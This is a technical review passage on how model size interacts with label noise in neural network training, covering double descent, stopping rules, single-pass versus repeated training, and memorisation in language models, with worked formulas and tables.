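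Matching networks on EMC equalises their capacity only for the labels used to measure it. Correct labels raise the EMC of convolutional networks more than that of perceptrons, so a pair matched on random labels will have unequal EMCs on clean labels, and probably at 20% noise too. Measuring EMC again at every noise rate would fix this but require many more training runs. EMC is also a mediator between size and robustness, because larger networks can fit more labels. A comparison at equal EMC therefore leaves out any effect that size has through capacity, including any harm from memorising more wrong labels.

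## Training epochs and the choice of stopping point

Larger networks usually need fewer passes over the data than smaller ones, both to learn the pattern in the labels and to memorise the wrong labels. After the same number of epochs, they may therefore be at a later stage of training.

When two networks are compared at the same epoch, a difference in training speed can look like a difference in robustness. The network that Baygorrea and Gomes trained on MNIST with 40% wrong labels had memorised a tenth of them by epoch 12 and half by epoch 20. Suppose a larger network went through the same stages in half as many epochs. At epoch 10, it would have memorised half of the wrong labels, while the smaller network would have memorised less than a tenth. The larger network would therefore have lower test accuracy at that epoch, even though both networks have the same best and final accuracy.

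Suppose the smaller network's accuracy after t epochs is A(t) and the larger one's is A(st), with s > 1. The larger network is ahead while both curves are rising and behind while both are falling. Stopping very early would therefore suggest that size helps, and stopping somewhat later would suggest that it hurts.

### How fast networks of different sizes memorise

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured how quickly language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters memorised WikiText-103 (about 103 million tokens). They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction given the text before it. Larger models needed steadily fewer epochs to memorise 90% of the tokens. Size made little difference at a threshold of 40%, which every model reached within a few epochs, and more difference at higher thresholds.

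This measure is the model's accuracy on its training text, so it includes tokens that a model could guess from general knowledge of the language. The team also added no errors to the text. Their result shows that larger models fit training data in fewer passes, but not that they memorise mistakes faster.

Earlier overfitting can't fully explain why the larger models memorised faster. Tirumala and colleagues found the first epoch at which each model's predictions on held-out text got worse, and the share of the training text memorised before that epoch generally rose with model size.

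Learning rate was another possible cause, because the models had not all been trained at the same one. The team retrained models of some sizes at a range of learning rates. At any fixed rate, the larger models still reached 90% in fewer passes. They were also less sensitive to the choice of rate.

The one exception was when models filled in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Smaller models then reached low memorisation thresholds faster, and larger models overtook them only at thresholds between 60% and 70%. Which size is faster can therefore depend on how much memorisation the experimenter requires.

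*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* gives a formula for the speed of memorisation in small transformers trained on random labels. The number of epochs needed to reach 99% training accuracy is roughly

T ≈ 12.1 · e^(11.1 f),

where f is the information in the labels divided by the model's estimated capacity, both in bits. For a fixed dataset, doubling the number of parameters halves f. A model with f = 0.4 needs about 1,030 epochs. Successive doublings in size reduce this to 111, 37 and 21. Equal epochs are therefore most misleading when some of the models have little spare capacity. The formula is a fit to values of f between about 0.02 and 0.51, and the paper does not derive it from a theory of training.

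The same paper measured how long the models had to train on correct answers before they could solve unseen division problems in modular arithmetic. This time also fell with size, but less steeply. Small models learned the rule faster than they could memorise an equal amount of random data, while larger models often memorised faster. Size can therefore change which process finishes first, as well as how fast each one is.

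Liu and Lu trained networks on arithmetic with partly wrong answers. Wider networks reached high training accuracy in fewer epochs on both the correct and the wrong answers. Each epoch was a single update computed from the whole training set, whereas each epoch in Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST experiment contained 235 updates, so epoch counts from the two papers are not comparable.

Liu and Lu's further finding, that networks fit wrong labels before correct ones, has much weaker support on MNIST than on arithmetic. After one epoch at 5% noise, their MNIST network reproduced 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, a network that has memorised nothing and names the true class for 2.86% of all images would match (100 − 2.86)/9 = 10.79% of them by chance. At 20% noise, the observed figure was 10.75% and the same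 calculation gives 10.79%. The MNIST results are therefore what one would expect without memorisation. Chance can't explain the arithmetic results, because with 113 possible answers a network would match less than 1% of the wrong labels by chance.

Image classifiers of different sizes can start fitting wrong labels at very different times. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. Their layer sizes imply about 3.7, 9.2 and 14.4 million parameters. The two larger networks began to fit the wrong labels rapidly at around epoch 1,000, and the smallest at around epoch 30,000. If training had stopped at epoch 10,000, the smallest network would have looked far more resistant to noise, although it later fitted the wrong labels about as well as the others. The networks also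 differed in depth, with two, four and six hidden layers, so parameter count may not be the cause.

The timing also depends on the noise rate. The table gives averages over ten runs of the single MNIST network that Baygorrea and Gomes used.

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when 10% memorised | Epoch when 50% memorised | Epoch when 90% memorised | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
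|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 20.0% |

Test accuracy peaked five to eight epochs before the network had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels. An experimenter who stopped only after seeing clear signs of memorisation would miss the peak. As the noise rate rose, the peak came earlier but the late stages of memorisation came later, so changing the noise rate does not speed up or slow down the whole process uniformly.

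### Test error across sizes and epochs

Nakkiran and colleagues mapped test error over both size and training time. They trained ResNet18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and plotted the error for each combination of width and epoch. They found three patterns:

- **Narrow networks** were too small to fit all the labels, and their test error kept falling as training went on.
- **Networks of intermediate width** could only just fit all the labels by the end. Their test error fell and then rose, so it was best to stop early.
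- **Wide networks** had test error that fell, rose as they came close to fitting every label, and then fell again.

The last pattern is double descent over epochs. It appeared with three optimisers and three learning-rate schedules, and the peak in test error moved with the point at which the network fitted its data. Wider networks reach that point in fewer epochs, so the width that looks worst depends on when the experimenter compares them. After a short run, a wide network may be at its peak error while a narrower one is still improving. With more training, the wide network may have recovered by the time the narrower one peaks.

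In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) looked more closely at low noise rates. They trained ResNet18s with widths of 4, 32, 64 and 92 on CIFAR-10 with 0 to 10% wrong labels, using ten random seeds per combination. The two narrower networks showed little or no second fall in test error at any noise rate. The two wider ones showed it once the noise rate reached about 2.5%, although at that rate the peak was hardly larger than the random variation in test error.

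Despite the second fall, error was not always lowest at the end of long training. At width 64, it was lowest at the end for noise rates of 2.5% to 5%, and at width 92 for rates up to 7.5%. At 10% noise, both networks had their lowest error during the first fall. These limits depend on the training settings, since Nakkiran and colleagues report that error can end below its first minimum at 10% noise.

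A network can fit all its training labels without its test loss falling a second time. Kubo and colleagues trained three networks of different sizes, and by the end of training all three had fitted both the correct and the wrong labels about equally well. Only the largest showed double descent, with its test loss starting to fall again after about 7,000 epochs. Test loss rose without recovering in the smallest network and did not rise in the middle one.

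In Baygorrea and Gomes's additional runs with stochastic gradient descent, their MNIST network fitted at least 99.9% of the noisy training labels, typically by epochs 113 to 122. At epoch 200, its test accuracy was still 39.8 points below its best on average, compared with 40.3 points in the main runs, where the network never fitted the labels so completely. Test accuracy did not recover in the roughly 80 epochs after the network fitted the labels, though it might have recovered later.

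### Why test error can fall twice

Nakkiran and colleagues explain double descent over epochs through effective model complexity (EMC), the number of examples that a training procedure can fit. Longer training raises EMC. On their account, test error peaks around when EMC passes the size of the training set and falls once EMC is well above it. Measurements by Gamba and colleagues are consistent with this account. They found that the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the training images, which peaks at the threshold width, also rises and then falls during training.

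Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, offer a different explanation: parts of a model learn at different speeds, and each part has its own best stopping time. They derived this for linear regression with many more examples than features. Let feature i have variance vᵢ and true coefficient θᵢ, let the noise in the labels have variance σ², and let α be the step size. After t steps of gradient descent, the feature adds approximately

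Uᵢ(t) = vᵢθᵢ²(1 − αvᵢ)^(2t) + (σ²/n)[1 − (1 − αvᵢ)^t]²

to the test error. The term on the left is the part of the pattern that the model has not yet learned (bias), which shrinks with training. The term on the right is the noise that it has absorbed (variance), which grows. Their sum falls and then rises, and it does so sooner for features with a larger variance.

Two features from their paper have variances of 1 and 0.0225 and coefficients of 1.5 and 10, so each adds 2.25 to the error at the start. With a step size of 0.05, the model learns the feature with the larger variance about 44 times faster. If σ²/n is 2, the combined error falls from 4.5 to 3.23 at step 16, rises to 3.83 at about step 77, falls to 3.06 at about step 670 and then climbs towards 4. This is double descent, even though the model has only two coefficients and cannot fit all its noisy labels. A larger step size for the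 slower feature would make the errors from both features reach their minima at the same step, lowering the best combined error to 2.12.

Heckel and Yilmaz then tried the same remedy on neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, the final layer learned faster than the layers before it. Reducing the final layer's step size removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. In a ResNet18, slowing the later half of the layers also removed it. The variance of the convolutional network's predictions kept rising during training, whereas in common explanations of double descent over model size, variance rises and then falls.

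Stephenson and Lee propose a related account, in which label noise mainly affects features that the network learns quickly. Error rises as the network absorbs this noise and falls again when it learns slower features that are informative and less noisy. To test this, they removed fine detail from the training images by keeping only the 100 largest principal components, which contain 90% of the variation. This eliminated the second fall in error and raised test error, as expected if the slow features lay in the missing detail.

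In another experiment, Stephenson and Lee replaced the final layer's weights at each stage of training with an approximation of the weights it would eventually reach. The peak disappeared at every noise rate they tried, up to 40%, and test error was no higher than under ordinary training. They argue that, strictly speaking, this is a counterexample to the EMC hypothesis, since the network's capacity passes the size of the training set without a peak.

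That conclusion is too strong, because the hypothesis says that error may rise or fall when EMC is close to the size of the training set and so does not require a peak. Replacing the final layer also changes how many examples the procedure can fit at each epoch. A peak far from the threshold would be better evidence against the hypothesis. The regression example has such a peak, but the hypothesis covers only procedures based on neural networks.

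A more decisive experiment would change the relative speeds of a network's layers without changing its EMC at any epoch. If the peak disappeared, the timing of the layers would be the better explanation. If the peak stayed where EMC equals the number of training examples, the EMC account would gain support. Adding training data could also help separate the two accounts. The EMC account predicts a later peak because the network needs more steps to fit more examples, whereas in the regression example, doubling the number of examples halves σ²/n and moves the peak earlier, from about step 77 to about step 58. This test would be less decisive because the layers of a deep network may not follow the regression formula.

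If the peak occurs because layers learn at different times, a learning rate that suits one network's final layer better than another's could change which size has the lower error at a given epoch, even if both networks have the same capacity.

### Stopping rules

Experimenters usually report one of three checkpoints: the last, the one with the best accuracy on correctly labelled validation examples, or the one with the best accuracy on validation examples with the same kind of noise as the training set. Baygorrea and Gomes measured how much accuracy their MNIST network lost under several stopping rules, compared with the best epoch. They identified that epoch using correct labels for the same images on which they scored the rules. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

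| Stopping rule | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last epoch | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Best on 5,000 noisy validation labels | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Best on 500 noisy validation labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Label Wave needs no validation set. It tracks how many training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops training when this number reaches its first minimum. The version in the table did best of those Baygorrea and Gomes tried, but they used correct labels to rank the versions.

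The choice of stopping point can make the same network look either fragile or almost unaffected by label noise. At 40% noise, the accuracy drop is 32.6 points if both the clean and noisy runs end at the last epoch, but 2.1 points if each uses its best epoch. Nearly all of this difference comes from the noisy run, because accuracy with clean labels was only 0.2 points lower at the last epoch than at the best.

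Noisy validation labels work well here because symmetric noise affects all checkpoints in the same way. If a classifier has clean accuracy A on K classes, its expected accuracy on labels with noise rate η is

A_noisy = η/(K − 1) + A · [1 − ηK/(K − 1)].

If η is below (K − 1)/K (90% for ten classes), the checkpoint with higher clean accuracy also has higher expected noisy accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise note that their clean and noisy test errors are linear rescalings of each other.

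High noise makes differences harder to detect. With ten classes, a difference of nine points in clean accuracy shrinks to seven points at 20% noise and to one point at 80%. Small validation sets are therefore unreliable at high noise, which is consistent with the larger loss with 500 images at 80% noise.

Asymmetric noise can make the rule pick a worse classifier even with unlimited validation data. Under pair-flip noise, a classifier that mistakes a class for the next one is marked correct whenever the label has been flipped the same way. At 40% noise, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and never errs towards the next class scores 54%. One that is right 88% of the time and always errs towards the next class scores 0.6 × 88 + 0.4 × 12 = 57.6%, so the rule picks the second. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments with 1,000 noisy validation images, the loss under pair-flip noise was modest,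 averaging 0.7 points on MNIST and 2.0 points on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

### How the stopping rule changes the ranking of sizes

Suppose the larger network leads by G points when each network is at its best checkpoint. If accuracy then declines by D_L points in the larger network and D_S in the smaller one, the larger network's lead at the last epoch is

G − (D_L − D_S).

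The ranking reverses if the larger network's extra decline is greater than its original lead.

Nakkiran and colleagues' ResNet18s show such a reversal. After 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with label noise, test error peaked among networks just wide enough to fit all the labels, which did worse than some narrower ones. When each network was evaluated at its best epoch, the peak mostly disappeared, and the wider networks no longer did worse. Extra width can therefore look harmful when final errors are compared, but generally not when lowest errors are. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, however, the peak remained even at the best epoch. Stephenson and Lee avoided that dataset because many of its original labels are wrong or ambiguous.

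The last epoch can also favour larger networks. In Stephenson and Lee's experiments at 7.5% noise, the last epoch was the best stopping point for width 92 but not for width 64. Reporting results from the last epoch would therefore lower the accuracy of only the narrower network. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's cats-and-dogs experiments are a stronger case, because only the small or shallow networks got worse late in training.

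Early stopping has the opposite bias if the experimenter ends training soon after validation accuracy stops improving. At 2.5% to 5% noise, this would stop training at widths 64 and 92 before the second fall in error, which led to their lowest error. Widths 4 and 32 had little or no second fall, so the rule would make extra width look less useful than it was. Training to the end and then choosing the best checkpoint avoids this problem but uses more compute.

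The spacing of checkpoints can also bias the comparison. In the MNIST experiment at 40% noise, accuracy peaked at about epoch 5. If a larger network trained twice as fast, it would peak at epoch 2 or 3. Saving a checkpoint every five epochs would then capture the smaller network at its peak, but the larger one only after its accuracy had begun to fall. Saving checkpoints more often early in training would reduce this bias.

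### Choosing checkpoints with clean labels

These experiments are meant to represent a setting where nobody knows which labels are wrong. A clean validation set shows when memorisation begins to reduce accuracy, which the noisy training labels do not show directly. Choosing one of 200 checkpoints takes at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information, but at 80% noise that choice raised the MNIST network's accuracy by 66 points. A score obtained this way is the highest accuracy the network reached during training, and a practitioner without clean labels may have no way to find the checkpoint that produced it.

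Clean validation also benefits some network sizes more than others. It helps most when accuracy falls far from its peak, so it can hide a large network's greater tendency to memorise, or a small network's failure to recover. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set is worse, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck, and this inflates the result more for a network with more saved checkpoints.

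Some practitioners have a few hundred carefully checked labels. They could use these labels to choose a checkpoint, train the network or find mistakes in the rest of the data, and a fair comparison would allow for all three uses. Clean validation labels also suit the narrower question of whether size changes the best accuracy a network can reach. To estimate what a practitioner would get from noisy data alone, experimenters can use noisy validation labels instead. Under symmetric noise of up to 60%, this lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by no more than half a point, even with only 500 validation images.

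## Training in a single pass over the data

In single-pass training, a network trains on each example at most once. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* that large language models usually train for one pass or a few. A wrong label is then unlikely to influence the network more than once, so results from image classifiers trained for hundreds of epochs may not carry over.

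### What the network learns when no example returns

Let θ be the parameters before a training step, x the next input, ỹ its given label and ℓ the loss. Let L_η(θ) be the expected loss on new examples with the same noise. In a single pass, no earlier step has used this example, so θ does not depend on it and

E[∇ℓ(θ; x, ỹ)] = ∇L_η(θ).

In a single pass, the parameters θ don't yet depend on an example's label when the model trains on it, so on average each step follows the gradient of the expected loss under the noisy distribution. This stops being true on a second visit, because θ already depends on the label. The training loss can then fall below the expected loss on new examples, and memorising wrong labels is one way this can happen. In a single pass, the model never revisits an example, so memorising its label can't lower the loss on a later visit.

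The loss on each new batch, measured before the update, is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen data with the same noise. In the theory of *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), single-pass training never produces a gap between training and test loss, while repeated passes over the data can. Wrong labels still add noise to individual updates, which slows learning and can make a pretraining run fail.

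### The target under symmetric noise

Suppose that an input x belongs to class y with probability p(y|x), and that symmetric noise then changes the label with probability η. The given label can be y in two ways. Either the true class is y and the label survives, or the true class is another one and the noise happens to pick y out of K − 1 alternatives. The noisy probability is therefore

q(y|x) = (1 − η) · p(y|x) + η/(K − 1) · (1 − p(y|x)) = η/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] · p(y|x).

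Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal q. With ten classes and η = 0.4, q = 0.044 + 0.556 · p, where p is the true probability of a class. A class with a true probability of 0.90 gets 0.54, one with 0.05 gets 0.07, and an impossible class gets 0.04. The model becomes much less confident, but the most likely class stays the same.

The classes stay in the same order as long as the factor in square brackets is positive, which requires η < (K − 1)/K, or below 90% with ten classes. This is the same limit as for noisy validation labels. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* derives it by calculating how much information a noisy label retains about the true label.

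Asymmetric noise offers no such guarantee. For example, an image might belong to class y with probability 0.7 and to class y + 1 with probability 0.3. Under 40% pair-flip noise, the probability of label y becomes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and that of label y + 1 becomes 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, so a perfect model of the noisy labels would pick the less likely class. For images split between two neighbouring classes, such a model would pick y + 1 whenever the true probability of y is below 0.75.

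At 50% pair-flip noise, even an unambiguous image is equally likely to carry its own label or the next class's, so accuracy should fall to about half its clean value. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, an 18-layer network fell from 94.2% to 40.7% on CIFAR-10 under this noise. Under symmetric noise at the same rate, it reached 85.4%. The paper attributes the drop to wrong gradients that can't cancel because they all point the same way. That is compatible with the calculation above, but the calculation also explains why accuracy fell so suddenly after still being 88.0% at 33% noise.

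### Why larger models can look robust

In the single-pass regime, a model does well on noisy data if it approximates q closely. A larger model can usually approximate a complicated function better, whether that function is p or q. It may therefore outperform a smaller model under noise for the same reason that it did on clean data. Such a result doesn't show how the model would perform if it trained on the same wrong labels more than once.

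Lin and colleagues worked this out for linear regression. Their model sees P random combinations of infinitely many features and has one parameter for each. It trains on n examples, once each, with shrinking steps. If the variance of the i-th feature is 1/i² and the noise in the labels has variance σ², the error beyond the unavoidable minimum is roughly

1/P + 1/√n + σ² · min(P, √n)/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The terms come from having too few parameters, too little data and noisy labels. The noise term grows with model size, as textbook theory predicts, but only until P reaches √n. The table applies the formula to a million examples.

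| Parameters | Too few parameters | Too little data | Noise term, σ² = 1 | Total, σ² = 1 | Total, σ² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.003 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.002 | 0.101 |

With σ² = 1, the case for which Lin and colleagues state their scaling law, performance keeps improving with model size. With noise a hundred times stronger, the smallest model is best under the same formula. This reversal depends on the step size. Cutting the initial step size to a hundredth raises the data term of the 1,000-parameter model to 0.010 but lowers its noise term from 0.100 to 0.010, which brings its total to 0.021, level with the small model's. Heavy noise could therefore make larger models look worse even in a single pass if every model used the step size that suits the smallest.

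Lin and colleagues conjecture that noise has no visible effect on the scaling of language models because training is so short, and that several passes would reveal it. They support this with experiments of up to seven passes, in which the usual scaling formula no longer fitted. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) complicates the conjecture. It analyses gradient descent on the full dataset and finds that, under its assumptions, the other errors still outweigh the noise term. After about n steps, gradient descent reaches the same error as a single pass, up to logarithmic factors. Because every step uses every example, it has by then visited each one about n times, so the noise a model absorbs must depend on the amount of optimisation as well as the number of visits.

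### Fixed and fresh noise

Fixed noise gives a mislabelled example the same wrong label at every visit, whereas fresh noise draws the label again each time. The two are identical in a single pass but very different when data repeat. Suppose a network is trained on an image 20 times under fresh symmetric noise at η = 0.4 with ten classes. On average the image carries its correct label 12 times and each wrong one about once, so a network that memorised all 20 labels could identify the correct label as the most frequent one. Under fixed noise, 40% of the images carry the same wrong label all 20 times.

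Wrong labels in real datasets normally stay the same each time the data is repeated. An experiment that redraws the noise on each repeat instead trains the model toward the noisy distribution q, much as single-pass training does, so it understates the harm that unchanging errors would do over the same number of epochs.

Redrawing the noisy labels instead of fixing them can make a large difference. In *DisturbLabel*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016) redrew some labels in every batch to prevent overfitting. Their small convolutional network kept its test error on MNIST below 2% at a nominal noise rate of 90%. The redraw could return the correct class, so 81% of the labels were wrong at any one visit. The true class still had a probability of 0.19, against 0.09 for each of the others. Baygorrea and Gomes used fixed noise at 80%, and their fully connected network ended at 20.0% accuracy. Architecture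 explains some of that gap, but the same network had reached 86.3% before it memorised the wrong labels.

Fresh noise can even improve accuracy. At nominal rates of 10% and 20%, Xie and colleagues got higher accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than without any regularisation. Averaging the noise into the labels beforehand gives the same expected gradient but brought almost no gain, so the randomness itself must matter. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) offers an explanation. In its analysis, a network trained with independent label noise first reaches almost zero training error, then drifts much more slowly towards simpler solutions that fit the data equally well. Comparing model sizes under fresh noise may therefore partly measure which size gains more from regularisation.

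The language-model experiments in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* also used fresh noise. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters learned to predict the next token from correct text, but each time a passage was used, the experimenters replaced some of the target tokens with new random ones. The baseline run of 600,000 steps covered the dataset about 33 times. If such a model learns q, the correct token's probability is multiplied by about 1 − η, which adds −ln(1 − η) to the loss on clean text. The loss on the noisy training text is then predictable too, because no model can predict a random choice among 50,257 tokens. The table compares these predictions with the reported losses, in nats per token, from runs of equal length.

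| Noise rate | Predicted rise in clean loss | Observed rise | Predicted training loss | Observed training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 3.78 | 3.87 |
| 23% | 0.26 | 0.30 | 5.14 | 5.36 |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 6.07 | 6.24 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.79 | 7.47 | 7.60 |

Most of the rise in clean loss comes from the lower confidence that q requires. The training loss stays slightly above its predicted level, so there is no sign that the model memorised noise, even after dozens of passes over the data. The rest of the rise may come from seeing fewer correct tokens. When the experimenters trained for longer to compensate and also used larger batches, the rise at 50% noise was 0.72.

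The term −ln(1 − η) is the same for every model, regardless of size. At 50% noise, it adds 24% to a clean loss of 2.87 but 35% to a clean loss of 2.00. Comparing percentage increases in loss would therefore make the better model, usually the larger one, look less robust, even if both had learned q equally well.

### Single-pass and repeated training side by side

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared training on repeated data with training in a single pass. In what they call the real world, a network trains on 50,000 images for 100 epochs. In the ideal world, the same network takes the same number of steps on 5 million images, each seen once. CIFAR-10 is too small for this, so they generated 6 million similar images with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate.

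They measured soft error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and stopped both runs once training error in the real world fell to 1%. Up to that point, soft error was similar in the two worlds. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, final soft error often differed by no more than 3 percentage points between the two worlds. A network that learns quickly from new images thus tends to generalise well from repeated ones, and larger networks' advantages in one regime should mostly carry over to the other.

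This finding does not extend to noisy labels, for reasons given in the paper. The paper argues that when labels are uncertain, the ideal-world network approaches a classifier that always picks the most likely class. A real-world network that fits its whole training set instead behaves like a sampler, picking each class as often as it occurs among the labels. For unambiguous images with 40% symmetric noise, the classifier would be right every time and the sampler 60% of the time.

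Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network behaved much like a sampler, whose accuracy would be one minus the noise rate. At noise rates from 20% to 80%, the network's accuracy after 200 epochs matched that figure or exceeded it by at most 6 points. Some networks that fit their wrong labels do better than this, including the larger networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová.

Soft error, the paper's main measure, hides this difference. The ideal-world network would give the true class a probability of 0.6 on every image, for a soft error of 0.4. The sampler would give the true class a probability of 1 on 60% of images and 0 on the rest, so its soft error would also be 0.4, even though the two networks' accuracies would differ by 40 points. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi chose soft error partly because it removes this gap, which suits their purpose but makes it a poor measure for label noise. They also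 report that the real and ideal worlds diverge with small samples, without augmentation, and when test error rises and falls during training, as it often does with noisy labels.

### Random text in pretraining data

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on web text with added random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by only about 1% with 20% noise. The training was not single-pass, although these small increases may resemble the robustness one would expect from a single pass. The models processed about 197 billion tokens from a clean corpus of 8 billion, which amounts to 20 to 25 passes, and the team generated the noise once, so it was the same in every pass.

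The effect was small because the random tokens formed stretches of gibberish separate from the real text. A model can recognise gibberish from the preceding tokens and predict badly there without changing its predictions for ordinary sentences. Ru and colleagues build their theory on this separation and show that a small enough share of such noise leaves the best model unchanged. If 20% of the tokens to be predicted in ordinary text had been random instead, the formula for q implies that the loss would have risen by 0.22 nats, or about 8% of GPT-2's loss. Their result therefore concerns irrelevant data, not wrong labels on otherwise normal inputs.

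The model was also too small to memorise much of the noise. In the 20% condition, the dataset contained about 2 billion random tokens of up to 15.6 bits each, or roughly 31 billion bits. At the 3.64 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, GPT-2 could store about 1.4% of that. Even the 1% condition contained nearly three times as much noise as the model could store. By the same rough estimate, a model would need over 8 billion parameters to memorise all the noise in the 20% condition. Ru and colleagues trained only one size, so they did not test whether repeated gibberish would affect a model large enough to store it.

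### Duplicates as hidden epochs

A network can train on the same text many times in a single pass over its dataset, because web pages contain text copied from other pages. A false statement that appears on 100 pages acts like fixed noise over 100 epochs. If annotators label 100 copies of a photograph independently, their mistakes act more like noise redrawn each epoch. The nominal number of epochs therefore doesn't indicate how often examples repeat or whether the same errors repeat with them.

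In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied memorised text in Pythia language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The training data and checkpoints for these models are public. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given its first 32 tokens produced the next 32 exactly. They then split the memorised passages by whether they occur more than five times in the training data.

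The researchers measured how training on other text affected each passage, to see why some passages need many copies to be memorised. Updates from other text tended to undo what the model had learned of heavily duplicated passages, so it needed repeated copies to restore them. The same updates hardly disturbed the rare passages, which the model could retain without much repetition. Removing duplicates should therefore reduce memorisation but not end it. The evidence for memorisation after a single exposure is weaker, since a passage in the rare group could have appeared up to five times, and the team examined only 32 passages of each kind per model. They say their results contradict Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise faster, though they agree that larger models forget less.

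### Memorisation after one pass in very large models

The gradient argument shows that a single pass gives no reward for storing a label, but it doesn't rule out storage. A gradient descent step with learning rate α on one example immediately lowers that example's loss by about α‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the loss. If the step is large enough and later steps don't undo it, the network may retain the example after training on it once.

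Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, tested this on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They continued training the pretrained models on long Wikipedia articles. Three groups of 200 articles appeared one, four or six times, and a fourth group was left out of training as a control. Afterwards they gave each model the beginning of an article's training text and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly.

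Models with 1 to 13 billion parameters reproduced fewer than 1% of the articles even after six passes. The 70-billion-parameter models reproduced about 5% after one pass. After six, the Llama 2 version reproduced 47% and the Llama 3.1 version 67%. The 405-billion-parameter model reproduced over 10% of the control articles before the experiment began, yet it memorised new ones more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models.

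Singh and colleagues think this last result probably arose because they used one set of hyperparameters for all sizes. The same doubt applies to the rest of the comparison. All models warmed up to the same peak learning rate of 0.0003 and used the same batch size, but a training step with these settings may change some models much more than others. The slow memorisation at 405 billion parameters shows that such a mismatch could be large enough to reverse a trend with size, although that result comes from a single run.

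The models also differ in their pretraining. Singh and colleagues say that Wikipedia was certainly in the Llama 3.1 training data, so the model had probably already trained on the articles before the experiment's single pass. That earlier training could have an effect too weak to show up in the control group but strong enough to speed up relearning. The smallest model also came from a separate project, TinyLlama. The cleanest comparison is within Llama 2, where the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models stayed below 1% after six passes and the 70-billion-parameter model reached 47%.

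The exact-match test exaggerates the contrast. If a model independently predicts each of the 50 tokens correctly with probability r, it reproduces the whole passage with probability r⁵⁰, which is 0.5% for r = 0.90, 8% for r = 0.95 and 61% for r = 0.99. A modest improvement in recall per token can therefore look like an ability that appears suddenly at a certain size, and the smaller Llama models may have stored much more than their scores reflect. Eichin and colleagues also found that, in the Pythia models, most individual tokens of memorised passages became predictable well before the passages passed the exact-match test.

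Another objection is that a model may reproduce text it has not memorised. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which a model can do without having seen that exact text. They count a string as memorised only if the model predicts it better than the best model trained without it, and argue that tests of plain recall greatly overstate memorisation. The overstatement could be larger for bigger models, which are better at guessing how a text continues.

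Two results from Singh and colleagues suggest that guessing explains little of the exact reproduction they observed. The 70-billion-parameter models did far worse on the control articles, whose endings should have been about as easy to guess. When the team repeated the training but left some tokens of each article out of the loss, exact reproduction fell to about the control level, even though the models still received the same articles as input.

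## Dataset size and the amount of noise

Researchers usually describe a noisy dataset by its noise rate, η, but the numbers of correct and wrong labels also depend on the dataset's size. Larger models often train on more data, so both numbers tend to change with model size.

### Noise rate and number of wrong labels

Let n be the number of examples, c the number with correct labels and w the number with wrong ones. Because n = c + w and η = w/n, any two of these four quantities determine the other two, as long as some labels are wrong. The table shows several changes to a dataset of 50,000 correctly labelled images.

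| Change to the clean dataset | Examples | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Replace 20,000 correct labels with wrong ones | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Add 20,000 wrongly labelled images | 70,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 29% |
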